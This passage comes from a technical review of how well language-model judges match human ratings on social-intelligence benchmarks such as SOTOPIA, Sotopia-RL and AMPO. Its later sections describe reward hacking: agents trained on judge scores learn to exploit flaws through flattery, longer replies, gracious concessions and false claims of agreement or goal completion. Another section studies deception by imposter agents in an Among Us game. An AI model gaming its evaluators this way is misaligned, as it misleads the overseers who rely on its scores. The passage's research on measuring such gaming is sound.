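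The cleanest test would be to have a current model score SOTOPIA's 222 human-rated episodes, then compare its correlations with the human ratings to GPT-4's. None of these studies did this. *SOTOPIA-Ω* (2025), which trains small models on conversations enriched with negotiation strategies, kept GPT-4 as its evaluator and cited the 2023 validation. That avoids using an untested judge, but it means an old model is scoring agents that now do better than the ones people rated.

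### When models only agree with other models

Some benchmarks report high agreement figures that involve no human ratings. One example is *Sentient Agent as a Judge* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), which simulates a person seeking emotional support from the model under test. After each reply, the simulated person thinks about how it feels and updates a numerical emotion score. The final score is the model's result. The abstract reports that this score correlates strongly with ratings on the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, a questionnaire psychologists use to assess counselling relationships, and that the correlation validates its "psychological fidelity".

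The simulated person's emotion scores have a correlation of 0.82 with a questionnaire about the relationship, but no client or counsellor filled in the questionnaire. DeepSeek-V3 filled it in from the simulated person's inner thoughts, and by default DeepSeek-V3 also played that person. A model that writes "I finally feel understood" will probably also raise its emotion score, and a second copy of the model will probably read the sentence as a sign of a good relationship. The correlation shows that the simulation is internally consistent, but real people might have felt quite differently after the same conversations.

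Zhang and colleagues report one set of results based on human opinion. They compare their ranking with Arena, a public leaderboard on which people vote between models' answers, and conclude that the two "diverge markedly". However, for the 11 models they list side by side, the Spearman correlation between the two sets of scores is about 0.68. The largest disagreement is over GPT-4.1, which ranks second on emotional support and eighth of the 11 on Arena. Arena's voters mostly judge general usefulness, so the comparison doesn't show how well the simulated person predicts human feelings.

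*Can Agents Read the Room?* (2026) compares three recent judges with one another: Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-27B. They labelled how far agents had achieved their goals in simulated social scenes with a visual component. All three gave the same label in 74.5 percent of cases, with a kappa of 0.612. On one type of task, these figures were only 55.5 percent and 0.394. Most disagreements were between neighbouring labels such as "achieved" and "partially achieved".

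Disagreement between judges limits how closely they can match human ratings. Whenever the three judges split, at least one of them must differ from the label a person would give. The judges in this study therefore couldn't have matched human labels more than about 91 percent of the time on average. Their actual agreement with people could be far lower, because all three may be making the same mistake when they agree.

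EQ-Bench 3, a leaderboard for emotional intelligence in role-play, relies on one judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which compares models' responses in pairs. The leaderboard converts the results into scores using Elo, a rating system from chess. Social Arena also publishes Elo scores, but they come from human votes, so of the two leaderboards, only Social Arena measures what people prefer.

### Which results can be compared

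This table includes only results with human judgments on one side, along with SOTOPIA's 2023 result for reference:

| Form of task | Study | Judge | Sample | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist | Chong and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 274 subgoals from 79 tasks | Kappa of 0.60 to 0.94 |
| Checklist | Ibrahim and colleagues | Three models from 2024 | 924 chatbot messages | About equal to agreement between raters |
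| Yes or no for each goal | Mou and colleagues | GPT-4o and others | 584 questions from 100 episodes | Accuracy, used to select judges |
| Numerical score | Zhou and colleagues | GPT-4 | 180 episodes between models | r = 0.71 on goal completion |
| Numerical score | Tang and colleagues | GPT-5 | 100 written explanations | r = 0.76 |
| Pairwise preference | Wang and colleagues | Four recent models | 152 pairs of replies | 43 to 45%, against 84% for a person |
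| Pairwise preference | RP-Bench | Several methods | Rankings of 20 models | ρ = −0.31 to −0.07 |

The numbers in the last column are on different scales, so a kappa of 0.84 isn't "better" than a correlation of 0.76. A rough conversion is possible between correlations and pairwise choices. If both sets of scores are bell-shaped, a judge with correlation r puts a random pair in the same order as the raters with probability

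½ + arcsin(r) / π

A correlation of 0.71 therefore corresponds to ordering about 75 percent of pairs correctly. On Social Arena, the judge correctly ordered an estimated 54 percent, at most, of the pairs with a clear winner, though any pair it called a tie counts as an error.

Part of that difference comes from the choice of pairs. A random pair of SOTOPIA episodes might include one that went very well and one that went very badly, whereas Social Arena pairs two short replies to the same scene, often from strong models. If SOTOPIA's goal scores varied half as much, the narrower range alone would reduce the share of pairs GPT-4 orders correctly to about 65 percent. The remaining 11 points could reflect the vaguer question, the less detailed instructions or noise in the experts' labels, so the difference doesn't show that GPT-5.4 is a worse judge than GPT-4.

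Comparisons within a study are safer than comparisons across studies because every judge reads the same material. Recent models in the same study barely differ in their agreement with humans. Social Arena's four judges are within two percentage points of each other, and the three in GroupToM-Bench have overlapping confidence intervals. Neither study included a judge from 2023, so they don't measure progress between generations.

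The persuasion data set in Omar and colleagues' replacement test is probably the best evidence that newer judges still fall short on open-ended social questions. Every judge failed on it, even though the test allows for disagreement among the raters.

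## Hard, deceptive and uncooperative interactions

In most SOTOPIA scenarios, both characters can get much of what they want and stay friendly, so a judge that simply rewarded pleasant conversations would often be right. It would go wrong when manners don't match results, for instance when a character lies charmingly or cheerfully gives in. An adversarial character here means one who works against another character or a user within the scenario. Text that an agent writes to manipulate the judge is a separate security problem.

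### Choosing hard tasks by the judge's own scores

SOTOPIA has a subset of difficult tasks called SOTOPIA-hard. To find them, Zhou and colleagues calculated a gap for each task:

difficulty = (average score of all models + 3 standard deviations) − (GPT-4's average score − 3 standard deviations)

The first part estimates the best score that any model might get, and the second estimates the worst that GPT-4 might get, with both kept within the limits of the scale. The 20 tasks with the largest gaps between the two estimates became SOTOPIA-hard.

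Three standard deviations is a wide margin, so the formula selects tasks on which GPT-4's scores vary widely as well as tasks on which they are low. Suppose two tasks each have an estimated best score of 10. On the first, GPT-4 averages 4 with a standard deviation of 1, so its estimated worst score is 1 and the gap is 9. On the second, it averages 7 with a standard deviation of 2.5, so its estimated worst score is 0 and the gap is 10. The formula rates the second task as harder, although GPT-4 does much better on it on average. GPT-4 probably had only five to eight scores per task, with partners of very different ability, so some of the variation in its scores came from the partners.

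Two later papers, *SOTOPIA-Ω* and *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding*, describe SOTOPIA-hard as 70 tasks rather than the original 20, and *SOTOPIA-π* uses 14 hard scenarios. Most likely, the original 20 tasks covered 14 scenarios, and later researchers ran each scenario with all five of its character pairs. If so, 50 of the 70 tasks are in the set because their scenario was hard for a different pair of characters. Scores on the 70 tasks aren't directly comparable with scores on the original 20.

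Only the GPT-4 judge scored every episode, so the scores in the formula are presumably its own. The formula would therefore leave out a task if a GPT-4 agent gave up its goal so gracefully that the judge still scored it 9, but would include one if the judge misread the scenario and marked GPT-4 agents down for no good reason. Because SOTOPIA-hard selects for failures the judge already detects, it is poorly suited to finding the ones the judge misses.

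Some tasks will also have been included through bad luck. Their scores should rise in new conversations even if the agents haven't improved, so part of any gain over the original GPT-4 scores on these tasks may not be real. New conversations won't remove the judge's misreadings of the scenario itself, because it can repeat them every time.

### People against GPT-4 on the hard tasks

Zhou and colleagues used the 20 tasks to compare GPT-4 agents with people. They collected 40 conversations between a person and a GPT-4 agent and 20 between two people, none of whom knew what their partner was. In this table, the GPT-4 judge's average comes first and the raters' second:

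| Agent and partner | Goal completion | Knowledge | Social rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with a person | 4.85 / 5.25 | 2.80 / 1.53 | 0 / −0.38 |
| Person with GPT-4 | 5.95 / 6.53 | 2.95 / 1.55 | −0.60 / −0.70 |
| Person with a person | 6.15 / 6.05 | 2.65 / 2.00 | −0.10 / −0.45 |

Both groups of people beat GPT-4 on goal completion by a statistically significant margin in the judge's scores, but only the people who talked to GPT-4 did so in the raters' scores. The fairer comparison is between the first and last rows, because both have human partners. In that comparison, people lead GPT-4 by 1.30 points in the judge's scores but by only 0.80 in the raters' scores, which isn't significant. The raters' scores therefore support the claim that people did better than GPT-4 when the two interacted, but give weaker support to the claim that people handle a human partner better than GPT-4 does.

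The samples are small. The judge's averages are all multiples of 0.05, as 20 whole-number scores per group would produce. In a group that size, changing one score from 2 to 8 moves the average by 0.3. The comparison also favours people by design, because the team chose the tasks based only on GPT-4's difficulties.

On social rules, the judge deducted no points from any GPT-4 agent, while the human raters deducted 0.38 on average. The judge's scores for the people who talked to GPT-4 were much closer to the raters' scores. This may be because people broke rules more openly, while the GPT-4 agents' politeness made their violations easier to miss, but nobody has tested this.

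### Telling a worse judge from a narrower spread

These averages don't show how well the judge and raters agree on individual hard episodes. Zhou and colleagues don't report separate correlations for hard and ordinary tasks, and neither do the three studies of difficult behaviour described below. The nearest figure is the 0.78 correlation on goal completion for characters played by people, who played only hard tasks. This is no lower than the 0.71 for models on all tasks, so there is no sign that the judge scored hard goals less well. But the 0.78 is imprecise and reflects human play as well as task difficulty.

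The 2023 ratings could give only a rough answer. A random sample of 180 conversations between models should contain about 8 from the original 20 tasks, or 28 from the larger set of 70. With 28 conversations, a correlation of 0.71 would have a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.46 to 0.86.

Even a precise pair of correlations would need care, because of range restriction. The size of the judge's typical error, σₑ, is more informative. If σₕ is the standard deviation of the human scores and r is the correlation, then for a judge with random errors

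σₑ = σₕ × √(1/r² − 1)

Here are some invented results for one judge:

| Episodes | Spread of human scores | Correlation | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks | 3.0 | 0.71 | 3.0 |
| Hard tasks, narrower spread | 2.0 | 0.56 | 3.0 |
| Hard tasks, narrower spread and worse judging | 2.0 | 0.45 | 4.0 |
| Hard tasks, wider spread | 4.0 | 0.80 | 3.0 |

Range restriction alone produces the fall from 0.71 to 0.56. The last row could realistically apply to current agents, because the best ones nearly always succeed on ordinary tasks but still fail at some hard ones. A judge could therefore correlate better with raters on hard tasks without being any better at judging those tasks.

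The error in this formula also includes noise from the raters, who may disagree more about a bitter argument than about a sale. A proper comparison therefore needs the raters' agreement on each group of tasks as well as the spread. If raters agree with each other equally well on two groups but the judge agrees with them less on one, the judge is doing worse on that group.

### Labelling lies in a game of Among Us

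In *Lies We Can See*, Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026) had agents play Among Us, a game of hidden roles, inside Minecraft. Two of the eight players are imposters, who secretly kill the six crewmates while pretending to be crewmates. Players move around a map and carry out missions, then hold meetings where they discuss who is guilty and vote to eject someone. Imposters can therefore deceive with actions as well as words.

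Two of the researchers read the logs of 48 games and listed 23 kinds of deception. An imposter might pretend to work on a mission, check for witnesses before a kill, invent an alibi, or report its own victim's body to look innocent. A judge, Qwen3.6-27B, then labelled the same logs in two passes, one for actions and one for speech, marking whether an imposter had used each kind of deception at each step of the game. The judge's labels agreed with the human labels at a kappa of 0.709, compared with 0.792 between the two researchers.

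The agreement is good, but the task is easier than catching a liar because the judge's prompt lists the imposters. The log also includes their private notes, such as a plan to fake a mission to blend in. The judge already knows who is deceiving whom, and has to identify the kind of deception and when it happened. A SOTOPIA judge has some of this advantage because it sees every character's goal and secret, but it doesn't see their private thoughts.

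The games give some indication of how much this information helps. In 96 of them, Qwen3.6-27B also played the crewmates, who had to work out who the imposters were, and they voted out both imposters in only seven. The comparison is imperfect because crewmates saw only part of the action and often won by finishing their missions first. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat 0.709 as a measure of lie detection.

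The human labels have limits too. Both labellers had helped build the game and had written the categories, so they shared an unusually detailed idea of what to look for. Ahn and colleagues asked a PhD student from outside the project to label five games without seeing their list. The student came up with 16 categories. Only 8 of the original 23 had an exact counterpart among these, though most of the others overlapped with broader ones. Outsiders would probably recognise much of the same behaviour but might categorise it differently. The 0.709 result was the best among five candidate judges on these games. GPT-5.4 reached 0.609 and GPT-4.1 reached 0.547.

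A smaller check comes closest to isolating a loss of judging skill. The agents in the 48 games were based on GPT-4.1-mini. On two further games with agents based on Qwen3.6-27B, all five judges agreed less with the human raters. Agreement fell to 0.623 for the chosen judge and 0.315 for GPT-5.4. Rater noise can't explain the drop, because the raters agreed with each other slightly more than before, with a kappa of 0.827.

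Two games are a very small sample, though, and part of the fall may be due to timing. Kappa requires a label on exactly the right step, whereas the study's other measure, F1, matches each label to the nearest step with the same label. F1, weighted by how common each kind of deception was, rose for two of the judges whose kappas fell. These two judges may have recognised the right deceptions but placed them a step too early or too late. GPT-5.4 did worse on both measures.

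### Interruptions, evasions and contradictions

*Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* (Kamoi, Godbole and colleagues, 2026) studies ordinary uncooperative behaviour in meetings and debates, such as interrupting, dodging a question or refusing to accept a settled point. Its framework, CoCoEval, tests whether conversations written by language models contain as much of this behaviour as real ones. The judge is o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025.

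Five PhD students and the judge first scored 54 conversations from 1 to 10 for consistency and collaborativeness. Some conversations were real and GPT-4.1 had simulated the others, but the students didn't know which were which. With one student left out at a time, the students' agreement averaged 0.521 for consistency and 0.441 for collaborativeness. The judge's agreement with the students was 0.546 and 0.586, at least as high as their agreement with one another.

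Mixing real and simulated conversations probably made it easier for the judge to agree with the students. In the main experiment, the judge's average collaborativeness score was 5.7 for real conversations and 9.7 for standard simulations in which GPT-4.1 wrote all 30 turns at once. If the students saw a similar difference, telling the two kinds of conversation apart would be enough to produce a good part of the correlation. Agreement on which of two real meetings was less cooperative could be lower. But the mixture can't be the whole explanation, because other judges did much worse on the same conversations. Claude Opus 4 reached only 0.223 and 0.177, and the better of two versions of GPT-5.1 reached 0.437 on collaborativeness.

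The students and the judge then marked individual turns that showed any of ten behaviours, in 36 conversations with 1,080 turns. The correlations below compare how often each behaviour occurred in each conversation:

| Behaviour | Correlation between raters | Judge's correlation with raters | Turns marked by raters, on average | Turns marked by judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interruption | 0.73 | 0.67 | 33.4 | 12 |
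| Evasive answer | 0.36 | 0.66 | 16.8 | 38 |
| Unclear intent | 0.21 | 0.67 | 9.8 | 42 |
| Persistent disagreement | 0.36 | 0.32 | 4.4 | 2 |
| Misunderstanding | 0.00 | 0.21 | 4.6 | 6 |
| Logical contradiction | 0.21 | 0.04 | 6.0 | 4 |

For the first three behaviours, the judge ranked conversations well by how often each behaviour occurred, but its counts were inaccurate. It marked four times as many unclear turns as the students did, but only about a third as many interruptions. A study that used these counts to decide whether a simulated meeting was as evasive as a real one could get the wrong answer despite the high correlation.

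The bottom rows are much less certain because the behaviours were so rare. The judge marked only two turns for persistent disagreement, so that correlation depends on two conversations at most. The results also varied greatly between judges. Neither version of GPT-5.1 marked any persistent disagreement, while Claude Opus 4 marked 32 turns, about seven times as many as people did. Its ranking of conversations by persistent disagreement still had the highest correlation with the students' ranking, at 0.59, even though it was the worst model at scoring whole conversations.

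Whole-conversation scores can also miss specific problems. When GPT-4.1 was trained on real conversations and wrote one turn at a time, its simulations scored almost the same as real conversations for consistency and collaborativeness. But the judge found 3.8 repetitive turns per simulation, compared with 0.7 per real conversation. Kamoi and colleagues checked by hand and confirmed that the simulations were often unnaturally repetitive.

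### Users who become hostile

*Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots on simulated users who justify bad behaviour and become angrier when challenged. A language model plays the user, following a profile based on an existing dialogue about an ethical problem. The user begins hesitantly, then distances itself from responsibility, expresses blame or contempt, challenges the chatbot directly and finally refuses to change its mind. In one example, a user defends stealing from a shop by saying the shop has insurance, and the chatbot keeps repeating the same refusal.

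GPT-4o scored five chatbots on four qualities from 1 to 10. Three trained annotators then rated 70 of the dialogues with the same instructions. Their reliability figures describe the mean of all three, so the square root of each gives the approximate ceiling for an error-free judge:

| Quality | Reliability of the raters' mean | Approximate ceiling | GPT-4o's correlation | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
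| Empathy | 0.720 | 0.85 | 0.652 | 77% |
| Respectful tone | 0.675 | 0.82 | 0.537 | 65% |
| Specificity and engagement | 0.716 | 0.85 | 0.382 | 45% |
| Ethical guidance | 0.688 | 0.83 | 0.339 | 41% |

Deng and colleagues advise caution about fine-grained ethical judgements because, they say, people agree less on them. Their figures don't support this explanation, since the raters were slightly more reliable on ethical guidance than on tone. A narrower range of quality is not an obvious explanation either, because GPT-4o scored the best and worst chatbots more than three points apart on all four qualities. GPT-4o may have been worse at recognising good ethical guidance, or may have applied a different standard from the annotators.

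The difference between empathy and ethical guidance is fairly large for a sample of 70 dialogues, with 95 percent intervals of about 0.49 to 0.77 for empathy and 0.11 to 0.53 for ethical guidance. An evaluator can see kind phrasing in a single reply, but judging guidance requires considering what the user has done and whether the chatbot should have pushed back. In the shop example, one evaluator might praise the repeated refusal for its firmness, while another might mark it down for giving the user no reason to stop.

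The study doesn't report whether agreement fell as users became more hostile. Its finding that chatbots fail more often as emotions escalate could therefore partly reflect changes in the judge's accuracy. The 70 dialogues are also too few to settle this for each of the study's six types of ethical risk, because each type would have only about 12.

### Two possible blind spots in one conversation

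An invented SOTOPIA episode shows how politeness and deception could each mislead a judge. Maya and Leo are friends who share a flat and need to renew their lease. Maya's private goal is to keep the larger bedroom, and Leo's is to get it without paying more rent. In turn 3, Leo says he shouldn't have to pay half of the heating bill because he is in the office every weekday. They then discuss cleaning, the deposit and a broken washing machine for ten turns. In turn 15, Leo says he needs the larger room because he works from home most of the week. Maya replies that she completely understands. She offers him the room "for now", with the rent unchanged, and suggests talking about it again some day. Leo thanks her, and they agree that it's good to live with someone so reasonable.

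Maya has failed because she lost the room and got nothing definite in return. Her goal score should be close to 0, with perhaps a point or two for any effort. A judge might still give her a 6 because the friends compromised amicably. Real agents behave somewhat like Maya. Zhou and colleagues noticed that when two characters had to choose music, GPT-4 tended to suggest that each pick a few songs, while people held out for what they wanted.

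The evidence for the hypothesis that judges overrate polite concessions is mixed. GPT-4o agreed with human raters more on empathy than on ethical guidance, as would a judge that gave too much weight to manner. But on SOTOPIA-hard, the GPT-4 judge gave GPT-4 agents goal scores 0.40 points lower than the raters did, when a bias toward courtesy should have made its scores higher. A direct test would be to rewrite Maya's lines so that she gives in curtly, keep the outcome the same, and have both the judge and new raters score the two versions. If the hypothesis is right, the judge's goal score for Maya would fall by more than the raters'.

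Leo's lie is a different problem because each of his statements is plausible by itself, and the contradiction appears only when somebody compares turn 3 with turn 15. A judge that misses it will probably give Leo 0 for social rules, and may score his relationship with Maya too high. The correlation of 0.04 for logical contradictions in the CoCoEval study is only weak evidence that judges miss contradictions like this. Contradictions were very rare, the students' agreement with each other was only 0.21, and both versions of GPT-5.1 reached 0.29. The study also didn't record how far apart the contradictory statements were, so distance may not have caused the low correlation.

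Researchers could test whether distance affects detection by moving Leo's first claim from turn 3 to turn 13 and checking whether the judge catches the lie more often. Comparing the judge with ordinary raters wouldn't be enough, because people who read a long transcript once may also forget what Leo said at the beginning. If the judge and both raters miss the lie and give him 0, their scores will count as perfect agreement in the validation study. The researchers need to write the lie into the conversation themselves, so that they know the right answer before anyone scores it.

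## Agents trained on a judge's scores

If researchers train an agent on the scores of a judge that misses lies like Leo's, the agent may learn that such lies raise its scores. Ordinary validation studies don't cover this problem, because the agent adapts to the judge, and the judge's errors can grow as the agent changes.

### How the judge's errors reach the agent

Suppose a model plays the seller of the antique chair in ten conversations and is then trained on the two that the judge scores highest. In one, the seller holds out and gets 92 dollars. In the other, the seller settles for 82 dollars but spends three turns warmly thanking the buyer. The judge gives both conversations a 9, but human raters would give the first a 9 and the second a 5. Training on both makes the model more likely to hold out for a good price and to end with effusive thanks. Both changes raise the judge's average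 score, but only the first raises the raters' average.

Picking the conversations a judge scores highest favours overrated ones, even when the judge is right on average. If the judge's score is the raters' score plus an independent random error, and the two scores correlate at r, then error makes up, on average, 1 − r² of the selected conversations' lead over the rest. At r = 0.71, the 2023 figure for goal completion, that is about half. The best two of ten conversations typically score 1.3 standard deviations above the average. If the judge's scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, that lead is about 2.5 points, of which about 1.3 are error.

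Random errors in the judge's scores give the agent nothing to imitate, but if the judge reliably overrates warm endings, the training data will contain too many of them. The judge offset (the judge's average minus the raters') therefore grows only to the extent that the judge's errors follow a pattern the agent can copy.

Reinforcement learning applies the same pressure more strongly. The agent tries several replies to the same situation, and each update makes the highest-scoring ones more likely, so a habit that was rare at first can end up in every conversation. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when an agent raises its score by exploiting flaws in the reward instead of behaving better.

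### SOTOPIA-π: GPT-4 chooses the training data

The clearest measurement of this effect comes from *SOTOPIA-π* (Wang et al., 2024), which trained Mistral-7B agents on conversations to which GPT-4 had given high goal scores. One agent learned from its own conversations, another from conversations between GPT-4 agents, and a third from GPT-4's and then its own. Each agent then had 28 conversations with GPT-3.5, using two pairs of characters in each of 14 hard scenarios. GPT-4 and two human raters scored each conversation. The human raters didn't know which character the trained agent was playing.

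| Agent | Judge's goal score | Raters' goal score | Judge offset | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B before training | 3.25 | 2.89 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| Trained on its own conversations | 3.96 | 3.32 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Trained on GPT-4's conversations | 4.82 | 3.55 | 1.27 | 0.73 |
| Trained on both | 5.71 | 4.29 | 1.42 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4 | 5.89 | 5.25 | 0.64 | 0.86 |

The best trained agent, a 7-billion-parameter model, is 0.18 points behind GPT-4 by the judge's scores but 0.96 points behind by the human raters' scores. The training did work, since the raters' average score rose by 1.40 points, but that is only a little over half of the 2.46-point rise in the judge's average.

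These numbers are uncertain. The judge also scored 140 conversations per agent in the same scenarios, and the gap to GPT-4 there was 0.58, so the 0.18 is partly due to chance. The raters' gap of 0.96 isn't statistically significant (p = 0.213). The published test implies a standard error of about 0.73, so the true gap could be anywhere from −0.6 to 2.5. The rise in the offset from 0.36 to 1.42 is also uncertain, with a standard error of about 0.65 if scores have a standard deviation of 3 points.

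The judge's offset did not grow on every measure after training. On the overall score it barely changed, from 0.84 before training to 0.85 for the best agent, and on believability it shrank from 3.00 to 1.91 because the raters' scores rose more than the judge's. However, it also grew on knowledge and on financial benefits, even though Wang and colleagues selected conversations by goal completion alone.

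Strict selection probably wasn't the main cause of the growth in the offset. The biggest increase, 0.91 points, came from training on GPT-4's conversations, where the filter was loose. The team also kept lower-ranked conversations that scored above the lower of the task's average and the overall average. Training on the agent's own conversations, with a stricter filter, added only 0.28 points for the original model and 0.15 for the model already trained on GPT-4's conversations. Mistral may have picked up GPT-4's manner without its skill, and a GPT-4 judge may score that manner highly, which would be a form of family preference. Training an agent on randomly chosen GPT-4 conversations would help separate the two explanations, but the study didn't do this.

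The best trained agent may also be giving in graciously, as Maya did over the bedroom, and getting too much credit from the judge for the friendly ending. The raters' scores for its partner, GPT-3.5, are consistent with this. GPT-3.5 averaged 5.55 for its own goal when it talked to the trained agent, which averaged 4.29, but only 3.64 when it talked to GPT-4, which averaged 5.25. Wang and colleagues take these scores as a sign that the trained agent and its partner reached agreement more often.

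### SOTOPIA-RL: a reward for each utterance

*Sotopia-RL* rewards single utterances instead of selecting whole conversations. After each conversation, GPT-4o rates how much each of the agent's utterances contributed to its goal, to the relationship and to gaining knowledge. *Sotopia-RL* multiplies each rating by the score for the whole conversation, so a contribution of 0.5 in a conversation that scored 8 gives a reward of 4. It then rescales the three rewards and averages them. A small model learns to predict this average from the conversation so far, and its predictions serve as the reward for training the agent, which is based on Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-4o also scores the finished agent, so the training reward and the main test come from the same model.

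Four annotators rated the utterances in 20 conversations to check GPT-4o's ratings. Their ratings correlated with one another at 0.82 on average and with GPT-4o's at 0.71. GPT-4o therefore identified reasonably well which utterances mattered, though the correlation doesn't show whether it consistently overrated some kinds of utterance.

For the main human evaluation, the team sampled 28 conversations per training method, two from each of the 14 hard scenarios. The partner in each conversation was an agent trained only to imitate GPT-4o (behaviour cloning). Four raters from inside the project first scored five practice conversations separately, then discussed their differences and agreed on a score for each. Two of them then rated each test conversation for goal completion without knowing which method had produced which agent.

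| Training method | Judge's goal score | Raters' goal score | Judge offset | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOTOPIA-π | 6.84 | 5.41 | 1.43 | 0.674 |
| Reinforcement learning, goal reward only | 7.21 | 5.80 | 1.41 | 0.754 |
| Full SOTOPIA-RL | 7.81 | 5.89 | 1.92 | 0.866 |

Going from SOTOPIA-π to goal-only training raises the judge's score by 0.37 points and the raters' score by 0.39. Adding the relationship and knowledge rewards raises the judge's score by another 0.60 points but the raters' score by only 0.09. The human scores therefore support goal-only training but give very little support to the combined reward, which is one of the two main contributions of *Sotopia-RL*. The paper nevertheless presents these scores as confirmation that its improvements carry over to people.

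They don't refute it either. If differences between agents are as noisy as in the SOTOPIA-π study, which also used 28 conversations per agent, the raters' gain of 0.09 is compatible with a true gain anywhere from −1.5 to 1.7. A study would need roughly 330 conversations per agent to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gain of 0.60. The judge's scores in this comparison are identical to its averages over the full set of hard conversations, so they may not come from the 28 that people rated. If they don't, part of each offset could be due to the judge and the raters scoring different sets of conversations.

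According to the paper's appendix, the raters also scored the behaviour-cloning agent, but the results table omits those scores. They would have shown how large the offset was before any reinforcement learning.

### How correlation and offset can rise together

The correlation between judge and raters climbed from 0.674 to 0.866 over the same three agents, which makes the judge look more trustworthy just as its offset reached its highest level. An invented example shows how this can happen. Two agents each have four conversations, and the raters give both agents the same scores:

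| Conversation | Raters, both agents | Judge, earlier agent | Judge, later agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 9 |
| 4 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Mean | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Correlation with raters | | 0.71 | 1 |

The judge overrates two of the earlier agent's conversations by 2 points, so its ranking of them differs from the raters'. It overrates all four of the later agent's conversations by 2 points, which leaves their ranking the same as the raters'. The average overrating has doubled from 1 point to 2, so the judge's scores show a full point of improvement that the raters' scores don't.

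Training could plausibly have caused the rise in correlation in *Sotopia-RL*. Suppose the judge gives 2 extra points for flattery. While the agent flatters in only some conversations, the judge's errors are uneven, which lowers its correlation with human scores. Once the agent flatters in every conversation, the errors are uniform and the correlation recovers. The rise could also have a more innocent explanation, such as a wider spread of human scores or chance, since each correlation comes from only 28 conversations. In the SOTOPIA-π study, the offset grew while the correlation fell, so a change in one doesn't reliably predict a change in the other.

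### Do five judges and five partners rule out reward hacking?

*Sotopia-RL* argues that its agent learned real social skill. On its definition, reward hacking means that the gains depend on one partner or one judge, or disappear when people do the rating. The team therefore repeated the evaluation with four other judges and four other partners. These are the judges' goal scores on the hard scenarios:

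| Judge | Behaviour cloning | Goal reward only | Full method | Gain from the last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.76 | 7.21 | 7.81 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4 | 6.76 | 7.35 | 8.25 | 0.90 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.06 | 6.49 | 7.35 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.83 | 7.05 | 7.75 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.19 | 7.49 | 8.05 | 0.56 |

All five judges rank the three agents in the same order, which is good evidence that the agent did not merely learn GPT-4o's quirks. But changing the judge exposes only errors peculiar to one judge, not errors that all the judges make. The five judges were all language models applying the same scales, and the team found that different models' utterance rewards correlated at more than 0.7. Every judge's scores rose by at least 0.56 points at the last step, while the human raters' scores rose by 0.09. Either the step brought a real gain that 28 conversations were too few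 to reveal, or the judges share a weakness that the agent learned to exploit.

Length is an obvious candidate for such a weakness, because a judge may give credit for long, thorough replies that a person would find tiring. The behaviour-cloning agent used 37 words per utterance, the goal-only agent 52 and the full agent 77. Conversations also grew from about 14 turns to almost 20, SOTOPIA's usual limit. The team cites these figures as evidence that the agent didn't collapse into short, formulaic replies. No experiment in the paper tests whether the judge favours longer replies, for instance by shortening the full agent's replies without changing what it offers or concedes.

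Wang and colleagues' work on adaptive social learning provides some evidence against this explanation. Their training method, AMPO, penalises answers that exceed a target length, because early versions of their agent wrote long answers without any better strategy. When they removed the penalty, the agent's output, including its private reasoning, grew from 647 to 1,617 tokens per turn, but the goal score GPT-4o gave it on the hard scenarios fell from 7.85 to 7.56. So GPT-4o doesn't always give longer output a higher score, although it could still reward moderately longer replies.

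GPT-4o scored all the experiments with different partners, so they can show whether the agent relies on one partner's weaknesses but not whether GPT-4o overrates the agent. The full method scored highest with every partner, but its lead over behaviour cloning ranged from 1.48 points with GPT-4o as the partner to 0.17 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

A later replication found a less consistent advantage. In *SocialRL*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent with the SOTOPIA-RL method on their own data and scored it with a DeepSeek judge. On the hard scenarios, it beat behaviour cloning by 1.75 points with Qwen2.5-7B as the partner and by 0.74 with Qwen3-8B. The two were about equal with Qwen3.5-35B, and the SOTOPIA-RL agent was 0.77 points behind with GPT-5.5. The original agent might have done better, because this version was trained by a rival team and scored by a different judge. Still,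 the pattern suggests that the agent partly learned how to handle weak partners.

### AMPO's alternative judges

AMPO's training rewards come from a judge, Qwen2.5-72B, which scores progress towards the goal out of 10 before and after each reply. The reward depends on how much of the remaining progress the reply makes. A reply that raises the score from 4 to 9 gains five of the six remaining points and earns 0.92 out of 1, before any penalty for length. An agent could therefore earn almost the full reward just by announcing a deal, if the judge scores the announcement as progress.

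Wang and colleagues list reward-hacking tricks that appeared during their experiments, such as declaring the goal 100 percent complete, claiming a consensus before any discussion, and summarising an agreement that nobody had made. They checked the final agent's conversations against the list and found none. This suggests the agent wasn't using crude tricks, but a list of suspicious phrases wouldn't catch an agent that had become a little too accommodating.

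The AMPO paper rescored its agent with Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.1 70B, two judges it describes as unvalidated on SOTOPIA. It compared the agent with one trained by GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. On the hard scenarios, AMPO led by 0.41 points with GPT-4o as the judge, 0.31 with Claude and 0.14 with Llama. Both agents had trained on the Qwen judge's scores, so if both had learned to exploit the same flaw, the inflation would largely cancel out in the gap between them. Scoring the untrained model with Claude and Llama would have been a better test of whether training inflates scores.

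Two other results are stronger evidence that AMPO taught real skill. Three annotators, who didn't know which agent was which, preferred its conversations to its rivals' and agreed with one another 73 percent of the time. Because they chose between conversations instead of scoring them, their answers can't be used to calculate an offset. The team also tested the agent in a buying and selling game that it hadn't trained on, which is scored by profit and so needs no judge. The Qwen-based agent's average profit rose from 11.90 before training to 17.94 after.

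### Human ratings in 2026 work

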